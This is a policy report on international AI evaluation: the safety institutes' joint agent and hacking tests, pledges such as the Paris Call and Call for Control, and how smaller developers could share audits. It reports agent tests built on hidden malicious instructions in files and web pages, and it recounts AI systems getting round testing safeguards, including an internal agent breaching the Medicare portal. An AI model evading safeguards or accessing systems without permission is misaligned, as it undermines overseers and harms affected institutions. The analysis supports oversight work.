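The members published their results on AI agents around their July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), lists every member except the United States as a participant, although the hacking tests used an American version of Cybench.

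Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that the agents couldn't cause real harm. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction, or requests so vague that a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person. The larger agent, a closed-weight model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one passed 23%.

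In the multilingual exercise, the best results in some categories had reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues think the drop may mean that agents are harder to make safe, but the pass rate measures competence as well as safety. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. Incompetence sometimes raised an agent's score too. Hidden malicious instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, and Canada's team suspected this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

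Automated grading was worse for agents than it had been for conversations. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports average disagreement with human graders of about 23% for one grading model and 28% for the other. The human graders also disagreed with each other at times, for instance over whether an agent that sends personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity has leaked it. The larger agent's pass rate in English is 57.1% in Canada's chapter of the full report and 60% in France's, perhaps because the two teams treated unclear cases differently.

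The UK led the hacking tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office on two open models. The testers varied settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. Raising the temperature hurt one model's performance but had little effect on the other's. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did. In one set of baseline runs, the models solved about 10% and 8% of the tasks in Cybench but 68% and 57% of those in Intercode, an easier benchmark.

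Some findings could save a small institute money. Ten attempts at each task gave hardly more certainty than five, and raising an agent's text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models, where a tight limit could make testers underestimate the danger.

Testers also found faults in the test environment, such as missing files and broken internet connections. They searched the transcripts and found signs of these faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. An institute that looked only at the scores would have attributed these failures to a lack of hacking skill.

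### The guidance of July 2026

In February 2026, the members published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations. UK AISI released it as *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and NIST, the American standards agency, announced it in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Members later wrote about some of the open questions: how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it, how much evaluators should disclose, and what evaluators should do first when resources are short.

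In April, Reuters reported that Britain had promised to publish best practice on evaluations at the Network's July meeting. The guidance appeared, and according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its completion coincided with the meeting in Seoul.

The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) addresses several of the problems that the joint tests exposed. It advises evaluators to decide exactly what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark. They should grade all outputs the same way, but may adapt prompts to each model if they want to measure the most it can do. This advice would have helped with the pilot's reading-comprehension scores, because each institute would have had to state what it was measuring. The paper also advises evaluators to record every prompt change and check automated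 grades against human judgement on a representative sample.

The guidance is for independent evaluators and is not binding. It may still gain some practical force in Europe, because the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

The guidance covers only automated tests that someone else has already built, mostly tests of capability. It leaves out simulated attacks on safeguards, evaluations of agents, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. These omitted subjects are much closer to what worried governments in 2026. The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, which the founders had named as an area for shared approaches, so two institutes could follow every step, arrive at the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. UK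 AISI says the members will next work on further practices, with particular attention to agents.

### Uneven capacity

The table lists each member's main tasks in the two larger exercises. Its entries come from Vij et al. and Seah et al., except those on the February 2025 hacking tests, which come from a separate summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

| Member | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
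|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran the tests in all ten languages | Ran the fraud and leakage tests in all nine languages |
| UK | Ran the hacking tests | Led the hacking tests and helped run them |
| Australia | Reran the Mandarin tests | Helped run the hacking tests; checked English grades |
| EU | Took part | Helped run the hacking tests |
| Japan | Translated prompts; reran the Japanese tests | Graded Japanese responses; checked English grades |
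| France | Supplied a hacking benchmark; graded French responses | Tried another model and grading prompt; graded French responses |
| South Korea | Translated hacking tests; graded Korean responses | Tried other models and settings; graded Korean responses |
| Canada | Graded Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu responses | Graded Farsi responses; analysed hacking transcripts |
| Kenya | Graded Kiswahili responses | Wrote ten fraud tasks; analysed hacking transcripts |
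| United States | Helped analyse the hacking tests | Not listed as a participant |

Every member could contribute something the others lacked, in several cases knowledge of a language, which is a good argument for including countries with small institutes. But Singapore and the UK did most of the work of running tests for everyone, and some contributions depended on very few people. In the multilingual exercise, for example, a single native speaker graded all the Telugu responses.

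Smaller institutes have also borrowed capacity. Australia drew on researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency CSIRO, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In the *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the UK promised to share its institute's priority access to a national computing facility for joint research with Canada, which was still setting up its own institute. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power or expertise to ask first which results would change a decision, and then to start with light tests to see whether heavier ones are worthwhile.

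The UK's greatest advantage may be its agreements with leading developers. It evaluated Claude Mythos in April 2026 on its own, outside the joint exercises. The Network's hacking tests had covered two open models that solved no more than about a tenth of the tasks in Cybench. The months between the tests explain part of the difference, but the UK could examine a leading developer's new model, while the Network's published work covered less concerning models.

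### Unreleased models

The members did not report testing an unreleased model in any of the three exercises. All the models they named were open-weight, so each institute could run its own copy. The agent exercise also included closed-weight models, which the members did not name. For a joint test of an unreleased model, the developer would have to give several institutes access or let one institute test it on behalf of the others.

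Having one institute test on behalf of the others would cost less and expose fewer of the developer's secrets, but the others would have to trust a result they could not reproduce. In the pilot, three teams found Singapore's error because they had all run the same test and could compare code, logs and transcripts. A developer's confidentiality terms might forbid that exchange. The tests whose results partner governments would have most reason to check also involve sensitive material. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible, but accepts that they should withhold details of successful jailbreaks and datasets on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

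Members could show each other such material in confidence, since the Network's founding statement allows them to share results where they think it appropriate. The nearest precedent is from the multilingual exercise, in which the UK ran a hacking benchmark that France had developed internally. France had to trust another institute with its questions, but both countries could already download the model being tested.

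## What have states and companies pledged jointly, and who stayed out?

The Network's members can share test results, but they cannot make a developer hand over an unreleased model. In the autumn of 2026, governments that wanted such access began asking for it publicly. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control on 21 September, and President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered states and companies behind the Paris Call on 9 November. Between those dates, the United States made separate arrangements with six companies and with China. No court could enforce any of these pledges. The lists of signatories differ a good deal, and several states and firms missing from one appear on another.

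### The Call for Control

The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is short. Its signatories warn that capable AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. They make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
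- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross thresholds of capability.

The request to companies uses the word "mandatory", but a developer can only promise to test its own models. Only a legislature can oblige its rivals to do the same, and no signatory undertook to pass such a law. The signatories also named no capability thresholds. If an institution had to convene states when a model crossed a threshold, its members would first need to agree on the threshold, and then on whether a given model had crossed it. The second step could be difficult, since the Network's institutes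 have struggled to agree even on a model's score in school maths.

Twenty-two leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Eleven of the countries are European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the Emirates. The group is much wider than the rich economies that writers usually mean by "middle powers" in AI.

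Half of the Network's ten members were on the launch list: Australia, Canada, the Commission, Kenya and Singapore. France, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the United States were not. For testing, the UK's absence mattered most because its institute has agreements with leading developers. Campaigners noticed the absence at once, and by the next day Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government was under pressure to sign, as Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Leaders of other countries can still sign the statement.

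### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

The Paris Call is longer, and companies signed it alongside governments. Some of its clauses are firmer than others. The table, based on the text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), separates what the signatories commit or agree to do from what they only recognise as important or offer to consider.

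| Who | Commits or agrees to | Recognises, or will consider |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a shared public repository; ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised | Better reporting of serious incidents; whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help |
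| Frontier developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; support independent evaluation "where appropriate"; be able to shut down models under their control | The danger when people strip the safeguards from open models; the need for real-time monitoring and for reporting lines that protect internal researchers |
| Governments | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | The need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |

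The promise to support outside evaluation applies only where evaluation is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and only in a way consistent with a company's "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already gives some outside evaluators access could therefore sign without changing anything. OpenAI's programme for outside assessors came a week after the Paris meeting, but the company had promised it in September, so the Paris Call probably had little to do with it.

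Developers made a firmer promise about shutdown. They must have ways to restrict, pause or stop a model, including during training and internal use. That would cover an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal. But someone has to notice a problem before they can stop the model, and OpenAI was slow to notice that breach. The signatories recognised the importance of real-time monitoring but did not specify how quickly it should work.

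The commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards is weak for a different reason: it covers standards set by national authorities, and few authorities outside the EU have set any that bind model developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are headquartered in the United States, whose government did not sign. If Canada or Norway passed demanding rules, the companies would already have promised to follow them, and a regulator could at least cite that promise.

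The repository could prove more useful. It might include red-teaming protocols (plans for simulated attacks on a model's safeguards), benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. According to Global News, a standard format would let people compare models and get past the cryptic warnings that companies often give about their own products. A country with two or three specialists could reuse a tested protocol instead of writing one. However, the signatories did not settle who decides which findings are sensitive, such as evidence that a new model can break into banks. They expect the Network to help make methods and results comparable, but its July 2026 guidance doesn't cover red-teaming or agents. Someone would have to write those parts of the common framework from scratch.

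The signatories of the Paris Call want to classify incidents in the same way and to share information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control and early signs of serious harm. They agreed that rapid alerts are important but did not set a deadline for them. By comparison, a British cybersecurity bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A delay like OpenAI's in reporting the Medicare breach would embarrass a signatory, but it would not clearly break the call's terms.

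The official versions differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy include verification among the areas where the signatories want immediate results. The same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) mentions only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The difference matters little, since none of the three commitments that follow creates a way for one party to check another.

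### Which states signed

The official lists of endorsers differ. Canada's list has six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and Global News also named Japan among the first endorsers.

Japan did not sign. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, told reporters the next day that Tokyo was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). The Dutch list of nine states appears to show who attended the meeting. It matches France plus the eight countries whose leaders joined Macron, as named in an Élysée communiqué cited in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still counted six states the evening after the Dutch government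 published its list. Britain or Sierra Leone could have joined later, because the Paris Call remains open, but six is the best-supported figure for the states that signed on the day.

Japan stayed out, although its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the meeting that loss of control over frontier AI was a new security challenge with effects that would cross borders. She argued that there could be several approaches to ensuring safety, including different forms of oversight, and that states should keep discussing them. She also promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched through the G7 in 2023, and promised to host an AI summit soon.

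Five of the six states, all but France, had already signed the Call for Control. The other 15 countries on the September list did not sign in Paris, and neither did the European Commission. The leaders of those 15 countries do not appear among the participants, so their missing signatures don't show that they refused. The list of participants also included no official EU representative, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. That absence is still strange, because the EU has the most developed law on general-purpose models.

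### Which companies signed

Canada's list names ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, but Stanciuc includes it. Four civil society groups also signed, including computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, LawZero, and the French nonprofit SaferAI.

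Most of the ten companies are much smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters. The Paris Call's specific duties apply to "developers of frontier models", a phrase the signatories did not define, so a company like Cohere may have taken on only the general promises to help with a common framework and share information. Those promises could still be useful to such a company, because small firms gain more than large ones from test methods that someone else has paid for.

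Canada's position is also delicate because its government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before the Paris meeting. Canadian officials would be overseeing a company their own government had invested in, which is a good reason to involve foreign or independent evaluators.

Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any Chinese company. BetaKit questioned how effective the commitments could be without broader support, especially from the two leading countries.

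### The American arrangements

Google and Meta had, however, signed a separate accord with President Donald Trump at the White House on 29 September, along with Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

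Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Call. The accord therefore covers more of the frontier developers, and a standing external auditor is a more definite check than anything the companies accepted in Paris. But the accord is between American companies and the US president. Other governments, such as Canada's or Kenya's, would learn what the auditors found only if a company or the US government decided to share it.

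The US government had announced its understanding with China four days earlier, after Trump met President Xi Jinping. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the Chinese government calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. An incident channel between the two states that host nearly all frontier developers could be very valuable in an emergency, but every other country depends on them to pass on any warning, even when the affected systems are on its own territory.

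The table compares these pledges with the Manchester Compact, a proposed agreement that Burnham announced at the end of November.

| Pledge | Binding? | Who checks it | What has followed or is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | No | Nobody; it asks UN members to explore an institution that could | The Paris Call's signatories cite it as groundwork; Australia, which signed it, plans its own law |
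| Paris Call | No | National authorities and independent evaluators, with no new powers | Open to new signatories; no timetable |
| White House accord | No | An external auditor and a board committee at each company | Trump promised to name an overseer |
| US-China dialogue | No | The two governments | An exchange was due by November 2026 |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet agreed | Independent experts, under Burnham's proposal | Leaders' summit on 27–28 November 2027 |

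Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call has a budget. Testing takes staff and computers, so it is particularly hard to believe that the Call for Control's second request, for countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation, will be met.

### Without teeth

Critics of the Paris Call have mostly objected to what is missing from it. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the Élysée's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that without regulators to follow up, the promises would fail as earlier voluntary ones had.

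Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Paris Call, but three weeks later their leaders proposed measures stronger than anything in it. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the US Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training runs and releases. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

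David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, answered that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture" because it would impose fixed costs that big developers can absorb and small ones cannot. The objection has some merit for firms the size of Cohere or Sakana AI, but it is a weaker argument against all binding rules, because a law could apply only above a threshold of compute or capability, as California's does. It also doesn't account for small models that anyone can download and alter, which safety advocates consider a separate danger.

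There is a reasonable case for voluntary pledges as a first step. Three large American companies accepted the Paris Call although their government did not, and a treaty between states could not have covered them unless the United States joined. Agreement also took only a few months. Contacts at the G7 summit in Évian in June led to a text in November, while even Australia's fast-moving bill has to wait until 2027. Legislators who write binding rules will also need agreed test methods and definitions of a serious incident, which the signatories could work out now.

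That argument depends on the signatories doing the work. The French presidency presented the Paris Call as the first text to bring together companies' commitments for a coordinated international response, but the text itself refers to the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. A government that keeps signing initial pledges may feel less pressure to go further. It would be fairly easy to tell whether the Paris Call is different by checking whether the repository contains test results.

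Companies have sometimes restrained themselves without a law requiring it. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed a stage of training for its next model by six weeks. No outside government had a right to check this, and rivals could not be sure the delay would last.

Chatham House, a research institute in London, has claimed that firm coordination will come only after a cross-border crisis. Events in 2026 fit the claim fairly well so far. A national bill in Australia and non-binding declarations elsewhere followed the Medicare breach. But the claim is hard to refute, since one can always say that an incident that drew a weak response was not enough of a crisis. Even if the claim is right, it is a reason to prepare, because governments that had already agreed on what counts as a serious incident and whom to call could use the first days of a crisis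 to contain it.

### Britain's own route

The British government has supported most of the aims of these declarations but has generally not signed them. In February 2025 it refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, citing a lack of practical clarity about global governance and concerns about national security, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. It did not sign the Call for Control at its launch. Burnham joined the November meeting by video and offered the AI Security Institute's help, but the UK is not on Canada's list of signatories.

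Burnham's alternative is the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. At the UN General Assembly in September, he offered the UK as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards on frontier AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Trump had told the same assembly hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence".

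Burnham set out his plan to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The AI Security Institute had warned him in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He asked for a Manchester Compact with four "guardrails": humans should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should benefit the public. He will also make the institute's expertise available to other countries, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

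For small states without their own testers, this last offer may matter more than the compact. But the British government did not say whether foreign officials could see results that the institute obtained under its agreements with developers, and if they can't, the offer amounts to training and advice. The British budget also includes £500 million for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This is domestic spending, and the government did not say how much would go to testing.

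The timetable is slow for a problem Burnham calls a "tipping point". Leaders would agree on the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He wants work to begin at once, and the AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the plan, which suggests Google may accept some form of international agreement even though it did not sign in Paris.

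### Who should belong

The choice of forum reflects a dispute about who should belong. Governments could form a US-led group of democracies, a group of middle powers acting without the two leading countries, or a UN body open to every state.

A group led by the United States would have the strongest legal position, because the US government could order most frontier developers to admit inspectors. Allies might also share sensitive test results with each other more readily than with China. But the Trump administration has shown little interest in leading one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call. Strictly requiring members to be democracies would also shrink the existing coalition, since it would presumably exclude the Emirates and Bahrain, which is one of only six states that signed.

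Middle powers could move sooner because they would not need Trump's or Xi's agreement to set up a repository, pool their testers or adopt the same definition of an incident. The Paris Call comes close to this model, though it unusually includes American companies. Mistral and Cohere are based in its six states, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not. If a developer declines a request, such a group can only apply pressure through its members' markets and laws.

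The Call for Control addresses its third request to all UN member states, which suggests a role for the UN. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that the UN has urged countries to work towards a common framework for managing AI risks. A body open to all states would give Kenya or Kazakhstan a say in rules that affect them, and China could join without accepting American leadership. However, its terms would have to be acceptable to both Washington and Beijing, and few governments would want to share the details of a successful attack on a model's safeguards with so many members.

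In *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause*, the journalist Andrew Marr argues that if politicians ordered the Western companies to stop, the technology would leap ahead in China. He concludes that any system of control needs the United States first and then China. This argument is persuasive for limits on training, because a developer that follows them may lose ground to one that doesn't. It applies much less to tests and incident reports. Singapore can learn from a British evaluation whether or not China takes part, and a warning about a rogue agent is useful even if only six countries receive it.

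Burnham's choice of the G20 is a compromise. The United States and China are both members, and the group is small enough for leaders to negotiate in one room. But it works by consensus, so Trump alone could block the compact. It also leaves out many of the states that have done most to start the process. Of the six countries that signed the Paris Call, only Canada and France belong to the G20. Finland and Norway, which launched the Call for Control, are not members.

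## How could smaller developers share audits and safety work?

A developer the size of Cohere or Mistral has far fewer customers than OpenAI, but its safety work is not proportionately cheaper. Questions that test whether a model could help make a biological weapon cost the same to write for a model with a million users as for one with a billion. Red-teaming needs the same kinds of experts at any company, and auditors have to learn how a company makes decisions before they can check whether it follows its own rules. When California lawmakers considered an early version of a bill on AI auditors, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wrote that audits were costly and the industry was still developing, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*.

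### A hypothetical bill for ten developers

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 million wants to test its models for dangerous skills and have one outside audit a year. The figures below are illustrative, but the audit cost is about the minimum that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a moderate-assurance audit. In the shared case, ten similar developers set up a joint body and split its costs equally.

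| Hypothetical yearly cost | Alone | As one of ten | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and updating tests | $1.5 million | $150,000 | All ten use the same tests |
| Red-team specialists | $2 million | $400,000 | The joint team is twice as large |
| Secure testing facility | $1 million | $200,000 | The joint facility costs twice as much |
| Outside audit | $1 million | $800,000 | Auditors reuse their methods but must examine each company |
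| Testing and fixing its own models | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nobody else can do this |
| Running the joint body | None | $100,000 | A new cost of $1 million in total |
| **Total** | **$6 million** | **$2.15 million** | |

Sharing the work cuts the developer's bill from 12% of its revenue to 4.3%. Each of the ten members pays an equal share of the joint body's $8.5 million budget and still spends $1.3 million of its own, for a total of $2.15 million. Doubling the membership would save each developer at most another $425,000, and probably less, because the joint team would have more models to test.

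A developer with revenue of $5 billion could pay the full $6 million with 0.12% of that, so it would have little financial reason to join. The small developers would have to manage without its money or offer it something else, such as influence over the tests.

### What they could share

Test suites are the easiest to share. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of technology companies and universities, uses its members' fees to maintain common benchmarks. In 2024 it released AILuminate, which grades a chatbot's responses to prompts in twelve categories of hazard. MLCommons publishes some of the prompts for practice and keeps others secret. A small developer can therefore get a result that buyers can compare with a large rival's. But the first version covered single exchanges with a chatbot, which are much cheaper to test than an agent's ability to break into computers.

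Singapore uses public money for similar work. Its media and technology regulator set up the AI Verify Foundation in 2023 and owns it, while companies join as members and contribute expertise. The foundation gives away testing software, including Project Moonshot, a toolkit for running benchmarks and red-teaming language models. In 2025 it paired companies that use AI with specialist testers. This helps a bank or hospital that has built an application on someone else's model, but a company training a new general-purpose model would still have to pay for more demanding tests.

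Companies can also share incident reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, uses its members' fees to run an information-sharing programme. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A small developer would benefit from such warnings because it sees fewer attacks on its own models, but it has to join to receive what members share in confidence.

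Telecommunications offers a useful example of a secure testing facility. From 2010, Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined its source code, and British officials later headed a board that oversaw the work. In 2019 the board could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff could not confirm that the code they had examined matched the software running on British networks. AI testers face the same difficulty in showing that the model they tested is the one customers use. Ten developers could share a similar centre and its staff, though they would all want to use it just before a release.

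Common commitments need the least money, since each company pays to keep its own promises. Cohere and Mistral made some when they signed the Paris Call, but signing doesn't provide them with any testing. Shared auditors are harder to arrange, and the American nuclear industry has the most experience with them.

### Who may join the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum chose this definition to admit more than the current leaders. A developer eight months behind them could qualify, but one 18 months behind probably could not. The definition still excludes a company that trains modest models and wants help testing them.

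According to the Forum's *Membership*, members must also publish guidelines for evaluating risks, support outside evaluations and show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. They must support the Forum financially for at least three years. These commitments are stronger than a declaration with no conditions for entry, but a small company may need the Forum's help before it can meet them.

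Representatives of the members sit on the Forum's operating board, so the companies with the most experience of frontier models control its work. The largest developers therefore also shape the best practices that others may later have to follow. Small developers could set up a separate body with easier entry requirements, perhaps using the AI Verify Foundation's free tools, but they would lose access to what the leading developers know about their own incidents.

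### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months later, according to testimony to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes the idea to a panel that President Jimmy Carter had set up, but Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* gives more credit to the utilities' chief executives, who thought they could handle regulators and poor plant performance better together.

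They also had a strong reason to watch each other. Camacho (2026) writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the founders believed one accident could ruin every nuclear company. Devanney, a critic of the federal nuclear regulator, emphasises the insurance arrangement, which he calls a "suicide pact". Under the Price-Anderson Act, all operators had to contribute if an accident at any plant cost more than the first layer of insurance covered. But in 1979 an operator owed at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, so the fear of losing public support was probably the stronger motive.

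INPO monitors data from every plant and sends teams to inspect them. The teams include INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other plants, and they judge how well a plant performs, not just whether it complies with regulations. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, the company then receives a confidential report, and if its managers don't fix the problems, INPO raises them with the board, which can lead to a shutdown or a change of executives. Members help to draft the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

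INPO membership is voluntary, but a utility would find it hard to leave. INPO's ratings affect insurance premiums, and Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also relies on INPO. Camacho says it has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO, and the commission's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process far more intrusive than anything the commission does. When a White House commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling in 2010, its co-chairman Bill Reilly said any such body would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation.

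Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and the country has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. The regulator also tightened its rules after that accident, so the record can't show how much INPO contributed. Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Avoiding shutdowns could therefore give utilities a return on their INPO fees.

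Newer companies are less convinced. Of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Scott Morris, a former official at the regulator, said that newcomers had not yet seen the benefits and tended to regard INPO as red tape. An adviser to one newcomer, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew what the regulator would require of small reactors. An AI body that relied on voluntary membership could also struggle to attract small, new developers, even though they would save the most by sharing costs.

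### Do AI companies share each other's risks?

Smaller developers share the political risk created by the leading ones. OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, and the regulator Australia plans in response would cover other AI companies too. The resulting rules could hurt a small developer more than OpenAI, so it has good reason to care how carefully the leading developers work, but it has no way to inspect them.

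AI developers face different financial risks from nuclear utilities. No law makes Mistral pay part of the bill for an accident at OpenAI, and customers who leave OpenAI may go to Mistral. Most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so an engineer from another plant could inspect the control room without taking any customers away. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. An engineer on loan from a rival might learn how a developer trains its models, and that knowledge could be worth more than the whole safety budget.

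INPO is therefore a better model for a joint inspectorate's powers than for its staffing. AI companies could copy the confidential reports, the appeal to the board and the rule that the institute makes the final decision on standards. But the reviewers would have to be permanent employees who don't also work for a competitor. The companies would also need something to replace the insurers, such as a law requiring developers to carry liability insurance, or large customers that buy only from members.

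### Obstacles, and what Illinois and California have done about them

Competition law limits what the companies can agree to. They can usually write tests together, but an agreement to hold back every model that fails one could look like an agreement to restrict supply. Companies can also use cooperation on safety as an excuse to do less. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. American companies can register joint research and standards work with the authorities, which limits the damages they would owe if they lost a competition case. Registration would not make an agreement to delay releases lawful.

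California's Senate Bill 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no exemption from competition law, so the engineers would be wise to discuss standards but not release dates.

Trade secrets are a more practical problem, since an auditor who serves ten rivals could carry information from one to another. The Illinois General Assembly's 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses this. It gives the auditor access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read it on the premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The developer then publishes a redacted report within 30 days. State officials can also ask to see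 the report, but they are entitled only to a redacted version. These protections make pooling harder, because a joint auditor could not freely use what it learned at one company to help the next.

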